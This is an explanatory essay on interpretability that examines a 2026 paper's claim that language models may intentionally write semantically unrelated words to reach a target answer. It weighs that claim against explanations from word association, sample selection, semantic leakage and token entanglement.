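# Whether language models intentionally use unrelated words to reach an answer

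## How a language model writes, and what the question asks

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. Given "A student listened to Einstein's lecture, and", it may write "he learned the theory of relativity". Students learn the theory of many things, such as music and evolution, so "the theory of" does not seem to indicate which one comes next. Did the model write "the theory of" in order to reach "relativity"?

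Huang, Zhang and Zhang (2026) raised the question with this example in *Challenging the Explanation Based on Preceding Tokens*. They found that wording of this kind can raise the probability of the answer, and suggested that a model may use it intentionally. They call "relativity" the target answer and "he learned the theory of" the preceding tokens, which are the text the model wrote between the prompt and the answer. They describe preceding tokens as semantically unrelated when their meaning gives no evidence for the answer. One could dispute whether "the theory of" fits that description.

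### One token at a time

A model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. In Huang and colleagues' test cases, the token "relativ" stands for "relativity" and "Dub" stands for "Dubai". The researchers track the probability of that first piece.

The network turns each token into a long list of numbers, called activations. Each layer revises the list, drawing on the lists for earlier tokens. At the last layer, the model uses these numbers to give every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. After "he learned the theory of", it might give "relativ" 30%, "evolution" 5%, and thousands of other tokens tiny probabilities (the figures are invented).

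In *Six misconceptions about large language models*, Lin (2026) distinguishes the model, which returns a probability distribution over tokens, from the decoding policy, which selects one token from that distribution. A greedy policy always takes the most probable token. Other policies draw a token at random, with more probable tokens drawn more often. The program then adds the chosen token to the text and runs the model again on the longer text, repeating the process until the text ends.

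A single continuation is one sample. If each token is drawn at random from the model's probability distribution, the same prompt might have led to "he fell asleep". Asking why the model wrote "theory" therefore means asking how much probability "theory" had at that step compared with, say, "principle", and what in the network produced that probability.

Once the model has written "theory", that word becomes input, just like "Einstein". This is why writing can help a model reach an answer. Many current models write a chain of thought, a stretch of reasoning text, before they answer. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, report that this lets models solve problems with many serial steps that they could not solve in a single run through the network. They also report evidence that the meaning and validity of the reasoning text can have surprisingly little to do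 with whether the answer is right. "He learned the theory of" is not a chain of thought in this sense. Huang and colleagues admit this about their examples in general, but they still conclude that nobody should interpret chains of thought by their literal meaning alone.

### Probability and log-odds

Huang and colleagues measure a model's confidence in a token by its log-odds. If the model gives the token probability $p$, the log-odds are

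$$C = \log\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

Log-odds of 0 mean a probability of 50%. Log-odds of −6 mean a probability of about 0.25%, since the odds are $e^{-6} \approx 0.0025$ and odds this small nearly equal the probability.

The log-odds scale makes changes among small probabilities visible. Each step of 1 multiplies the odds by about 2.7, so a rise from −6 to −4 multiplies them by about 7.4. That rise takes a token's probability from 0.25% to 1.8%, while the same rise from an even chance would take it to 88%. An answer can therefore gain a lot in log-odds and still be very unlikely.

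### Whether writing word by word rules out looking ahead

A program that only ever predicts the next token could still be aiming at a later one. Inferring that it cannot is an example of what Millière and Buckner call the redescription fallacy, which treats the objective that shaped a system as a full description of what the system does. Grzankowski, Downes and Forber (2024), in *LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors*, likewise think that the word "just" understates what the models do. These arguments show only that looking ahead is possible.

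The mathematics is more definite, and it cuts both ways. The probability of a whole text is the product of its next-token probabilities:

$$P(x_1 x_2 \dots x_n) = p(x_1)\,p(x_2 \mid x_1)\cdots p(x_n \mid x_1 \dots x_{n-1}).$$

*Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction* (Cao and Vempala, 2025) points out that generating a document token by token is statistically equivalent to generating it whole. For example, one program might pick a complete ending before it writes anything, choosing "the theory of relativity" with probability 0.6 and "the principle of equivalence" with probability 0.4, and then type it out. Another program might pick no ending in advance. After "he learned the", it draws "theory" with probability 0.6 and "principle" with probability 0.4, then continues word by word. Both programs produce the same sentences at the same rates, so nobody could tell from the output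 which one chose its ending first.

The equivalence doesn't account for computing effort, which does depend on the order of writing. Cao and Vempala give the example of a text that begins "The prime factors of 49990139543 are". A program can easily produce this text if it may choose two primes first, multiply them and then write out the sentence. A model working from left to right has to find the factors after the product is already written, and it fails once the numbers pass a certain size.

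*Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?* (Wu, Morris and Levine, 2024) starts from the fact that a model reuses its earlier activations at later steps, so errors on later tokens during training also adjust the computation at earlier positions. This could lead to what the paper calls pre-caching, where the model computes something useless for the present token because it will help with a later one. Or the model may leave "breadcrumbs", meaning that what it computes for the present token happens to be useful later as well.

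To distinguish pre-caching from breadcrumbs, the researchers trained some models without the training signal from later tokens. On an artificial task that required advance work, ordinary models learned to pre-cache and the models without that signal did far worse. On ordinary English, small models the size of GPT-2 did only slightly worse without it, which points to breadcrumbs. The gap grew with model size and was no longer negligible at 2.8 billion parameters, which is still small by current standards. However, *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) describes a minimal lookahead puzzle, finding a path through a star-shaped graph, on which models trained by next-token prediction struggle because they learn local shortcuts. Next-token training can therefore lead a model to prepare for later tokens, but does not guarantee it.

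Wu and colleagues studied whether a model prepares activations for later use, but the Einstein sentence concerns whether it chooses words for later use. In the first phase of training, the model predicts text that already exists. Whatever it predicts after "he learned the", the next word it receives is the one the human author wrote, so training doesn't reward it for choosing a word that would help later. Later phases can favour such words, because developers reward whole responses that people prefer.

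### Looking inside the model

If the output cannot settle the question, the activations might. Millière and Buckner distinguish two conditions for an internal state to represent something. The state must carry information about that thing, and the system must rely on that information. Researchers have different tools for testing each condition.

Someone might want to know whether "relativity" is already present in the activations when the model has read "Einstein's lecture, and" but has written nothing. With probing, they collect activations from many prompts, label each with the answer the model went on to give, and train a small classifier to predict the label. If the classifier works on new prompts, the activations contain information about the answer. The logit lens needs no training. It applies the model's own final step to activations from a middle layer, which shows which tokens the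 model would favour if its computation stopped there. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of these methods, notes that this is an approximation, since a middle layer may not encode things the way the last one does.

Neither tool shows that the model uses what the researcher finds. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, imagine a model that only writes 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. A probe could probably read many of its future tokens from its activations, even though the task needs no planning. The Einstein case has a similar problem. Because the name is in the prompt, a probe might recover "relativity" from any trace of the name, whether or not that trace affects the choice of "theory".

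To show use, researchers have to interfere.

- Ablation sets a chosen part of the activations to zero or to an average value, and shows whether a behaviour depended on that part. In one study that Millière and Buckner cite, erasing the information about whether a noun was singular or plural damaged the model's choice of verb form.
- Steering, in the description of *Neural Representations as New Modes of Interactivity* (2026), pushes activations in a chosen direction to bring about a behaviour. In practice the researcher adds a vector that stands for a concept, and a matching change in the text shows that the direction can influence what the model writes.
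- Activation patching copies activations from one run into another, and shows which of them carry the difference between the two runs. Zhang and colleagues describe a case in which researchers blurred the words "Space Needle" until the model stopped answering "Seattle", then restored the original activations place by place to see which brought the answer back.

Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes how the company's researchers interfered with a word before a model wrote it. They suppressed the concept "rabbit" when the model was about to write a rhyming line, and the line ended in "habit". When they injected "green", the line ended in "green".

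*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) holds that patching allows "definitive causal claims". Zhang and colleagues also rank such interventions as the strongest methods available, but add that they can introduce artefacts. Zhang and colleagues' more careful view seems right. A researcher who adds a large enough "relativity" vector learns what the model can be pushed into writing, which may differ from what it does without it.

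### Three claims in one phrase

"The model intentionally uses these words to reach the answer" runs together three claims:

1. The preceding tokens raise the probability of the target answer.
2. The model produced those tokens *because* they raise it.
3. The model had an intention, in the full sense in which a person has one, to reach the answer by way of those tokens.

An experimenter can test the claim about probability by changing the words and measuring again how likely the answer is. The result does not depend on where the words came from, so "Merry" makes "Christmas" more likely even if the experimenter typed "Merry".

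The claim is that the model writes "theory" because the word makes "relativity" *more* likely. This implies that the model would have written something else if "the theory of" had no effect on the probability of "relativity". But the same sentence could also appear because "relativity" is already likely. After a mention of Einstein, "the theory of relativity" is a likely phrase, and a good predictor gives a high probability to the first word of any likely phrase.

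Even if a model did produce the words because they help, a full intention might require more, such as a stable goal or beliefs about what the words will do. Lin holds that current models have no unified beliefs or intentions, and would reserve such terms for carefully specified functional roles. Millière and Buckner describe views ranging from calling any such talk a category error to literally ascribing beliefs and intentions to models. An intention can also fail. A person can give a hint that helps nobody, so a model could in principle intend its words to help even if they don't.

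In their abstract, Huang and colleagues describe the model as intentionally *using* unrelated tokens, but in their discussion they write that they "cannot exclude" the possibility that it intentionally *generates* them. These claims differ because a model can use words already in the text without having put them there for that purpose. The measurements they report are of probability.

They nevertheless take their result as a sign that the model may be acting intentionally. The rival explanation is that ordinary word association and the way the experimenters selected their samples produced the result, without the model aiming at anything. Among people who think a model could have intentions, some would look for them in behaviour, by checking whether the model changes what it writes once the outcome is guaranteed. Others require a particular kind of inner state, but disagree about which kind.

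## The experiment suggesting that models use unrelated words to reach an answer

Huang and colleagues published a short paper at the July 2026 meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics, a leading conference on language technology. They tested whether the wording of a model's text can push the model towards an answer even when the meaning does not. They reworded the text while trying to keep its meaning, then measured the answer's log-odds again.

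### How the researchers made their samples

The researchers began with well-known people in physics, psychology, political science, history and literature, and listed answers strongly tied to each one. For Einstein the answers included "relativity" and "spacetime", and for Freud "subconscious" and "psychoanalysis". OpenAI's GPT-5.2 then wrote opening sentences for the prompts that contained the name but no other word related to the answers. In one, a student wanders through Freud's old study on an autumn afternoon. Other prompts mention a landmark such as the Taj Mahal or the Burj Khalifa, and the answer is usually a place name.

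LLaMA 2-7B, Meta's 7-billion-parameter model from 2023, continued each prompt. The researchers stopped the model and kept the sample as soon as one of the listed answers appeared, and discarded the sample if none appeared within 40 tokens. In one sample, a visitor passes a classroom where Einstein is speaking and asks what he is saying. The reply is that he is "talking about the theory of", and the next token is "relativ".

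GPT-5.2 also paraphrased each set of preceding tokens. Its input included only those tokens, not the prompt or the answer. It was instructed to keep the exact meaning, change the wording as much as possible, and avoid adding facts or hinting at any answer. In the classroom sample, "talking about the theory of" became "going on about the principle of".

Hiding the answer from GPT-5.2 was sensible, since a paraphraser given the answer might have favoured or avoided it. But some paraphrases are poor. In the Burj Khalifa sample, LLaMA wrote that a traveller "had come to", and the next token was "Dub". In the paraphrase, the traveller "came here to", which leaves no natural place for "Dubai" because "here" already gives the destination. In the Big Ben sample, "the Houses of" became "the UK", which adds a fact. The comparison therefore reflects some changes in grammar and content as well as wording.

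### Rewording the text while the name stays

Write $x$ for the prompt, $u$ for the preceding tokens, $u'$ for their paraphrase and $r$ for the first token of the answer. The first experiment measures

$$C(r \mid u, x) - C(r \mid u', x),$$

where $C$ is the log-odds. A positive difference means that the model was more confident of the answer after the original wording.

In 82.4% of the samples, the paraphrase lowered LLaMA 2-7B's log-odds for the answer by more than 1, leaving the answer with less than 37% of its earlier odds. The log-odds fell by that much in 52.9% of the samples for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a model of about the same size that DeepSeek trained on reasoning text from its much larger model R1.

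Einstein's name is in the prompt before and after the change, so the evidence for "relativity" is the same. If only the meaning of the preceding tokens mattered, and the paraphrase preserved that meaning, the log-odds should have stayed about the same.

This seems to conflict with an earlier result in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham, Chen and colleagues, 2023), which tested whether the phrasing of a 175-billion-parameter model's reasoning contained hidden useful information. Another model paraphrased the beginning of the reasoning without seeing the question, and the original model continued from there. Accuracy hardly changed on almost all of the eight multiple-choice tasks.

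Both results can be right because the experiments measured different things. Lanham and colleagues counted correct answers. If a paraphrase lowers the probability of the correct answer from 99% to 95%, the log-odds fall by about 1.65. Huang and colleagues would count that as a large effect, but the correct answer is still the most likely one.

*Do reasoning models use their scratchpad like we do?*, a 2025 post on the Alignment Forum, describes a related test on a more capable model. The experimenter took 10,000 correct examples of mathematical reasoning from an early version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had another Claude model paraphrase them, and trained the base model of Claude 3.7 Sonnet on the paraphrases. The trained model solved nearly as many problems on a mathematics benchmark as a copy trained on the original reasoning. However, training let the model adapt to the new wording, whereas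 Huang and colleagues gave the paraphrase to a model that had not been trained on such wording.

More recently, *Uncovering Superficial Cues That Affect Confidence in LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports that suppressing certain short phrases with little content in a model's reasoning changed its confidence in its answers. The phrases that raised confidence included "maybe" and "option hmm let try". But such phrases don't favour any particular answer the way "the theory of" favours "relativity".

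### Removing the name

With Einstein in the prompt, "the theory of" might help only in combination with the name. For the second experiment, Huang and colleagues therefore took out the name as well. Einstein became Lily or James, and the Burj Khalifa became "the building". Writing $x'$ for the changed prompt, the comparison is now

$$C(r \mid u, x') - C(r \mid u', x').$$

In LLaMA 2-7B, the original words still raised the answer's log-odds by 2.24 on average, which multiplies the odds by about 9.4. If an answer's log-odds started at −6, they would rise to −3.76, and its probability would rise from about 0.25% to 2.3%. The model would still write something else almost 98% of the time. In the DeepSeek model, the log-odds rose in 58.8% of the samples and fell slightly in the rest.

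Huang and colleagues call the effect "transferable" because the words still push the model towards "relativity" in a story about Lily, who has no connection to physics. This is their most interesting result because it means the effect can't come entirely from the name.

Some of the preceding tokens are related to the answer. "The tallest building in the world" is a good clue to Dubai, even without the building's name. But the paraphrase contains "the highest building in the world", which is much the same clue, so it can't explain much of the difference between the two versions.

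The researchers also tried to find out which words did the pushing. They used Integrated Gradients, a method that divides a model's output among the input tokens. It starts from a neutral input $\bar{e}$, changes it gradually into the real input $e$, and adds up how strongly the output $F$ responds to each token along the way:

$$A_i = (e_i - \bar{e}_i) \cdot \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\big(\bar{e} + \alpha (e - \bar{e})\big)}{\partial e_i}\, d\alpha.$$

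Here $e_i$ is the list of numbers that represents token $i$, and $A_i$ is that token's share of the change in the output. The shares add up to the total change. Huang and colleagues approximated the integral in 1,000 steps and reported that the analysis gave no new insight. Even a clear result would have shown only which words affected the answer, not why LLaMA had written them.

### How many samples there were

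Huang and colleagues do not say how many samples they used. In the *Responsible NLP Checklist* (2026) they completed for the conference, they state that an appendix gives the dataset statistics, but the appendix lists 15 cases, described as a subset, and gives no total.

The percentages probably come from 17 samples, the smallest number that can produce 82.4% (14 out of 17). The other two percentages also fit 17 samples, at 52.9% (9 out of 17) and 58.8% (10 out of 17). This is an inference, and 34 or 51 samples would also fit, but 17 fits well with a list of 15 cases described as a subset.

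If there were 17 samples, the uncertainty is large. The intervals below use Wilson's method, a standard one for proportions in small samples.

| Result | Model | Reported share | Count out of 17 | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log-odds fell by more than 1, name kept | LLaMA 2-7B | 82.4% | 14 | 59% to 94% |
| Log-odds fell by more than 1, name kept | DeepSeek model | 52.9% | 9 | 31% to 74% |
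| Original words raised the log-odds, name removed | DeepSeek model | 58.8% | 10 | 36% to 78% |

The LLaMA result is probably not luck. If each sample had a 50% chance of a fall of more than 1, at least 14 of the 17 samples would show one about 0.6% of the time. The DeepSeek result without the name is much weaker, because a fair coin gives at least 10 heads in 17 tosses about 31% of the time.

The 50% benchmark is wrong for the DeepSeek result with the name, because a fall in log-odds of more than 1 is rarer than a fall of any size. A more useful comparison would be how often the paraphrase *raised* the log-odds by more than 1.

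The intervals also assume that the samples are independent, which they are not. Einstein, Newton and Obama each appear twice among the 15 listed cases, and both Einstein paraphrases replace "theory" with "principle". The true uncertainty is probably larger than the intervals in the table.

The DeepSeek figures have another problem. Huang and colleagues name only LLaMA 2-7B as the model that wrote the preceding tokens, so the DeepSeek model seems to have only read LLaMA's text while the researchers measured its probabilities. If so, the DeepSeek results can show that the words affect a second model, but only the LLaMA results can help explain why a model wrote them.

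Both models are also small by current standards, and LLaMA 2 was three years old when the paper appeared. A much larger model might plan its wording more, or depend on it less. As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have published a replication or a reply.

### The case for intention

Huang and colleagues word their conclusion cautiously, writing "may intentionally use" in the abstract and "cannot exclude the possibility" in the discussion. They do not claim to have found an intention. The experiment did not test for one, so its results could hardly have ruled it out.

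There is a better case for this reading than the one in the paper. LLaMA could have continued the classroom story in many ways. If it had written "the principle of", "relativity" would have been less likely to follow. In about four samples out of five, the wording it actually wrote favoured the answer by a clear margin over a wording with roughly the same meaning, though nobody had asked it to lead up to that answer. If the answer had no influence on the model's choice of words, one might expect them to help in some samples and hurt in about as many others. The second experiment shows that the advantage remains without the name, so it comes at least partly from the words.

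The weak step is the expectation that help and harm would balance out. Ordinary word association could upset that balance, and so could keeping only the texts that reached an answer. The researchers tested how changing the words affected the answer, but the case also needs a test of whether making the answer more or less likely changes the words that lead up to it. For example, they could have suppressed "relativity" inside the network and checked whether LLaMA still wrote "the theory of".

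The samples are short pieces of storytelling with no question to answer, and Huang and colleagues admit that these are not chains of thought. "Relativity" counts as an answer only because the researchers had put it on a list. Their warning about reading chains of thought literally therefore rests on an analogy between these stories and real reasoning.

### Nearby words as a relay

Huang and colleagues also propose an explanation of long-range dependency, the influence of early words on much later ones. They suggest that the words a model writes in between can carry part of this influence. For example, "Einstein" makes "the theory of" more likely, which in turn makes "relativity" more likely.

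The idea fits the way a model generates text. The probability of reaching the answer after some stretch of text is a sum over everything the model might write first:

$$P(r \mid x) = \sum_{u} P(u \mid x)\, P(r \mid u, x).$$

The prompt appears twice in this formula because it affects which words $u$ the model writes and also affects the answer directly once those words are there. In a complete relay the direct effect would vanish, so after "the theory of" it would make no difference whether the lecture was Einstein's or Lily's. That seems very unlikely, but the proposal by Huang and colleagues needs only a partial relay, which requires no intention.

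The second experiment supports one step of the relay, since it shows that the words push the model towards the answer even without the name. Measuring how much of Einstein's influence passes through the words would also require comparing the same words after "Einstein" and after "Lily".

Research on how much context models need is compatible with a relay. In *Short-Context Dominance*, Vakilian, Wang and colleagues (2025) hid the earlier part of a text from three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters and gradually revealed more of it. In 75–80% of cases, the last 96 tokens or fewer were enough for a correct and confident prediction, even in documents thousands of tokens long. Recent words may already carry what the model needs from earlier ones. But many words may not depend on anything far away, and the study included only words that the models could predict confidently in the first place.

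Huang and colleagues propose the relay to explain long-range dependency, but by the 96-token standard their samples contain only short-range cases. LLaMA wrote at most 40 tokens before the answer, and "Einstein" appeared in the single sentence before those tokens, so the name was close enough to count as local context.

A relay could also work through activations. While the model processes "the theory of", it can store information about the earlier token "Einstein" at those later positions. He, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Late Attention Layers Alone Can Copy Entity Tokens*, looked for such storage in Qwen3-8B, a model of similar size. Their prompts introduced a name, as in "Einstein is my friend", and then asked the model to repeat it. When they stopped the answer position from reading the name directly, so that it could use only the surrounding words, the model almost always failed, which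 means it had generally not stored the name at those words' positions.

In one exception, the model recovered the name noticeably more often when the researchers added "a physicist" after "Einstein", although it still failed in most cases. False descriptions did not help, and "a human" hardly did. Many people are physicists, so the model could not have worked out the name from the description alone. Apparently, words that are true of a person and closely associated with their name can carry forward some information about the name. "The theory of" might do the same for Einstein, but nobody has tested that phrase.

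Such storage can't explain Huang and colleagues' second experiment. The prompt mentioned Lily, not Einstein, so the activations had no information about Einstein to store, and the effect had to come from the words themselves. In ordinary writing, both the stored information and the words could contribute.

Two other studies give mixed support. *Reading Between the Dots* (2026) describes information passing from a question, through meaningless filler text, to the answer in the much larger DeepSeek V3. Dangal and Shakya (2026), in *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, examined whether small words such as "of" and "the" form a chain that passes context along. They made small models draw 16–24% more heavily on these words over short distances, but on balance this did not improve the models' predictions.

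There is also a theoretical reason why a relay could be useful. Prystawski (2023), in *Why think step by step?*, considers a chain of variables in which each depends on its neighbour. A model may have often seen A with B, and B with C, but never A with C. Prystawski proves that the model can then estimate C from A more accurately by going through B than by going directly. In tests on language models, the intermediate steps helped only when the training data had this local structure.

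Einstein and relativity do not fit that pattern, because many texts mention them together. A model can go straight from one to the other, so a step in between would help little. The theory predicts the greatest benefit when the name and the answer rarely appear together, but Huang and colleagues deliberately chose answers strongly associated with the names.

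## The view that word association and sample selection explain the result

Huang and colleagues chose answers that are usually associated with the names in the prompts, and kept only the texts in which LLaMA reached one of those answers. A sceptic can say that these two choices would produce much the same result with any decent text predictor, including one that does no planning beyond the next word.

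### The same association in both directions

Write $p(r \mid x)$ for the probability that the answer comes after whatever the model has written, averaged over everything it might have written. Write $p(u \mid r, x)$ for how often the preceding tokens are $u$ among the texts that do reach the answer. The probability that the model writes $u$ and then $r$ can be worked out from either end:

$$p(u \mid x)\,p(r \mid u, x) = p(r \mid x)\,p(u \mid r, x).$$

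Dividing both sides by $p(u \mid x)\,p(r \mid x)$ gives

$$\frac{p(r \mid u, x)}{p(r \mid x)} = \frac{p(u \mid r, x)}{p(u \mid x)}.$$

If the answer is some number of times more likely once the words are present, the words are more common by the same factor in texts that reach the answer than in texts generally. This is a form of Bayes' theorem, and it holds for any source of text.

So if "theory of" makes "relativity" eight times as likely, then "theory of" must be eight times as common in texts that go on to "relativity" as in texts overall. The finding that the words help is therefore the same as the finding that the model tends to write them before the answer. The derivation doesn't depend on why the model wrote the words.

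Linguists use the logarithm of this ratio, called the pointwise mutual information, to search for collocations, which are words that occur together far more often than they would by chance. "Theory of relativity" is an example.

### Keeping only the texts that reach the answer

Suppose a model has no lookahead. It picks a phrase with fixed probabilities, then picks the next word with probabilities that depend only on that phrase. The figures here are invented.

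| Phrase | How often the model writes it | How often "relativity" follows | Both together | Share of texts that reach "relativity" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "theory of" | 10% | 60% | 6.00% | 81.6% |
| "principle of" | 5% | 10% | 0.50% | 6.8% |
| anything else | 85% | 1% | 0.85% | 11.6% |

"Relativity" appears in 7.35% of the texts. Someone who reads only those texts will find "theory of" in about 82% of them, although the model writes that phrase only one time in ten.

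Suppose we run the paraphrase experiment on this model, with a paraphraser that swaps "theory of" and "principle of" for each other and whose other changes make no difference. The log-odds of "relativity" are 0.4 after "theory of" and −2.2 after "principle of", so a swap moves them by 2.6. Across all the texts, rewording lowers the log-odds in 10% of cases and raises them in 5%. Among the texts that reached "relativity", it lowers them in 82% and raises them in 7%. (The figures are invented, so the match with the 82.4% that Huang and colleagues report is a coincidence.) In those texts, rewording lowers the log-odds about twelve times as often as it raises them, which would make the model appear to favour helpful wording even though it has no goal.

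This is a selection effect, and it doesn't depend on the particular numbers. For any model, the average advantage of the preceding tokens over the texts that reach the answer is

$$\sum_u p(u \mid r, x)\,\log\frac{p(r \mid u, x)}{p(r \mid x)} \;=\; \sum_u p(u \mid r, x)\,\log\frac{p(u \mid r, x)}{p(u \mid x)} \;\ge\; 0.$$

The right-hand side is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is never negative and is zero only if the words make no difference to the answer. In the example it is +1.50, while the same average over *all* the texts is −1.47. The case for intention relied on the idea that, without any aim, words would help about as often as they hurt, but we shouldn't expect this in texts that someone kept because they reached the answer.

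The formula compares the words with the model's average text, whereas Huang and colleagues compare them with a paraphrase. But the paraphrases were not filtered in the same way. GPT-5.2 wrote them without seeing the answer, and they were kept even if LLaMA would have written something else after them, so they would probably fall back towards the ordinary level.

The stopping rule adds another selection effect, because LLaMA could write the answer at up to 40 places and the researchers measured the log-odds at the place where it did.

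The decoding policy may matter too. Huang and colleagues state in an appendix that they applied no temperature scaling and no top-k or nucleus sampling, which are common ways to adjust how randomly tokens are chosen. This suggests greedy decoding, although it is also consistent with sampling from the unadjusted probabilities. If the decoding was greedy, the answer was necessarily the top-ranked token after the original words, so rewording could lower its rank but not raise it. Its probability could still rise, for example from 40% to 60%, and its log-odds would rise with it. In LLaMA the log-odds never rose, and even the samples outside the 82.4% showed a small fall.

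In the DeepSeek model, the paraphrase slightly raised the log-odds in 11.8% of the samples. This result fits a selection effect, because the filter depended on what LLaMA would write and should work less well on another model. It also fits the idea that LLaMA picked words that work on LLaMA, so it doesn't help us choose between the two explanations.

Selection alone can't explain the experiment with Lily, because the researchers selected the texts while Einstein was still in the prompt. The sceptic also has to appeal to word association, and can point out that "theory of relativity" is a fixed phrase no matter who gives the lecture.

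### Rereading the test cases

Fixed phrases might explain the effect in four of the 15 published cases, where the paraphrase breaks a collocation. In both Einstein cases, it removes "theory of" before "relativity". ("Principle of relativity" is also a phrase in physics, but a much rarer one.) In one Newton case, it changes "law of" to "rule of" before "universal", which presumably begins "universal gravitation". In the Big Ben case, it removes "Houses of" before "Parliament".

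In five more, the paraphrase reads badly just before the answer or changes what can follow:

- "The discovery of" gravity becomes "the discovery process of" gravity.
- A student at the Taj Mahal who "had come to" India now "had arrived to" India.
- A spectator who asked Churchill for his "thoughts on the" war now asks what he thinks "about" war, without "the".
- A photo "published in the" New York Times (the answer token is only "New") becomes an image "presented at the", which sounds more like an exhibition.
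- The traveller at the Burj Khalifa "came here to" Dubai.

In a case about Stephen Hawking, "a model of the" universe becomes "a prototype of the" universe. A prototype is different from a model, and few people write about prototypes of the universe.

That leaves five fair tests, each of which rewords one phrase. Obama is "pondering the" instead of "thinking about the" economy. A man near Obama was walking "past the" instead of "by the" White House. A sign at the Statue of Liberty has "You are now entering" instead of "Welcome to" America. Angkor Wat "embodies" Cambodia instead of being "a symbol of" it, and Mount Fuji is "the defining emblem of" Japan instead of "the iconic symbol of" it.

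These five samples are the best cases for Huang and colleagues. LLaMA's log-odds fell in all five, as they did in every other sample, and a broken collocation or bad grammar can't be the whole explanation. A sceptic would say that weaker word associations are enough to explain the drop. People write "Welcome to America" more often than "You are now entering America", and "a symbol of" a country more often than "the emblem of" one.

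The Cambodia case also doesn't meet the researchers' own condition. The preceding tokens describe the largest religious monument in the world, a temple built in the 12th century. This description is real evidence for the answer, as "the tallest building in the world" is for Dubai.

The style of the paraphrases may also matter. GPT-5.2 often used stilted wording. For example, it changed "had used to record" to "had adopted to chronicle" in a sentence about Einstein's notebook of theories, and "replied that he was reading" to "informed that he was engaging with" in one about Newton and a book. LLaMA wrote the original text, so the original was probably fairly ordinary text for LLaMA and the paraphrase was not. A model may become less sure of *any* likely continuation after odd text, so some of the fall in log-odds might not be specific to the answer.

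A simple program that counts every three-word sequence in a large collection of text and predicts each word from the two before it would reproduce the central example. It would give "relativity" a much higher probability after "theory of" than after "principle of". The probabilities would be the same for Lily as for Einstein, because the program uses only the two preceding words, which don't include the name. The program would therefore show the effect in both experiments without having any intentions.

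The predictions of real language models can come surprisingly close to those of a table of word counts, though the models are not such tables. *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (Michaelov, Levy and Bergen, 2025) examined more than 1,400 saved versions of models with 14 million to 12 billion parameters. It used three simple measures: how common a word is, how often it follows the preceding few words in a body of text, and how close its meaning is to the context. Together these explained up to 98% of the variance in the probabilities that the models gave to words in ordinary sentences. That is the best figure, not a typical one, and over many thousands of words it still leaves room for exceptions. As training went on, the models' predictions came to match counts of longer and longer sequences. Such counts are good at predicting words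 like "relativity" after "theory of".

### Irrelevant words that shift the output anyway

Collocation explains the effect of words next to the answer. Looser associations can affect the answer across sentences, even when no fixed phrase connects the words. Gonen, Blevins and colleagues named this semantic leakage in *Does Liking Yellow Imply Driving a School Bus?* (2024). They gave GPT-4o the text "He likes yellow. He works as a", and it continued with "school bus driver". They define leakage as an undue influence of a word's meaning that makes the output more closely related to the word than one would expect in natural text.

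To measure this leakage, the researchers wrote 109 prompts containing an irrelevant concept and paired each with a control prompt that left it out. They then checked which output was closer in meaning to the concept. If the concept had no influence, the output of the prompt containing it should be closer half the time. In all 13 models, the figure was clearly above 50%. LLaMA 2-7B, the model that wrote Huang and colleagues' samples, scored between 65% and 73%, depending on the similarity measure. Leakage in the LLaMA models was highest under greedy decoding.

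The literal meanings of idioms also leaked, even though the sentences used the idioms figuratively. In one prompt, a woman gets cold feet before a speech, and a day later she stays at home because she "got hurt in her". GPT-4o's next word was "ankle".

The experimenters wrote these words themselves, so the models can't have chosen them to reach an answer. The influence doesn't seem to serve any purpose either, since "school bus driver" is no better an answer than "accountant". Words therefore affect a model's output whether or not the effect is useful. When Huang and colleagues find that wording pushes a model towards "relativity", one should expect that result by default, even if the model has no intention.

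Models leak a concept into their answers even when it describes somebody else, so the leak is not just a sensible guess that a man who likes yellow might enjoy driving a yellow bus. *Guilt by Association* (Chen, West and Gonen, 2026) tested this with prompts such as "Henry likes koalas. Michael's favorite food is". All nine models still leaked, and four leaked more than when both sentences were about the same person. In a second experiment, a sentence about someone walking past a cosmetics store shifted the log-odds between "she" and "he" by 0.66 on average, compared with 0.81 when the person shopped there, so the presence of the words alone had nearly the same effect. Similarly, "the theory of" still favours "relativity" when the story is about Lily.

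Leakage doesn't seem to go away as models get larger. *Scaling Down Semantic Leakage* (2025) started from the hypothesis that small models might leak less because they fail to capture the associations. According to *Can You Keep a Secret?* (2026), the larger models did leak more. *Can You Keep a Secret?* itself studies models that are told to hide a secret while writing an unrelated text. Any influence of the secret on the text's theme would go against those instructions, so it would be odd to call it intentional.

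Leakage can also build on itself. When Gonen and colleagues asked GPT-4o for a story about a child named Coral, it set the story in a coastal town and filled it with seashells, crabs and dolphins. Each of these words presumably made the next sea word more likely. Such a chain of associations would produce the same story even if the model had no plan to write about the ocean.

### Tokens that rise together

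A more mechanical explanation is that raising one token's score generally changes the scores of others, including some with unrelated meanings. In its last step, the model scores each token $t$ by multiplying its final activations $h$ by a fixed list of numbers $w_t$ for that token and adding up the products, giving a score of $w_t \cdot h$. If something in the network raises token $a$'s score by adding a little of $w_a$ to $h$, the score of another token $b$ changes in proportion to $w_a \cdot w_b$. LLaMA 2-7B has 32,000 tokens but only 4,096 numbers in $h$, so these lists can't all be at right angles to one another, and $w_a \cdot w_b$ can't be zero for every pair.

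According to Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Zur and colleagues proposed in 2025 that such entangled tokens explain subliminal learning. In subliminal learning, a "teacher" model told to love cats writes only sequences of numbers, and a "student" model trained on those numbers sometimes comes to prefer cats too. If a model that favours "cat" also favours certain numbers, the teacher's numbers would reflect its preference.

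Entanglement could also affect the Einstein sentence. Einstein's name makes "relativity" more likely, and if "theory" were entangled with "relativity", "theory" would become more likely as a side effect. The model would write "theory" because "relativity" was already active, not because "theory" helps the model reach it. This would look much like planning to someone who only checked whether "relativity" was active beforehand.

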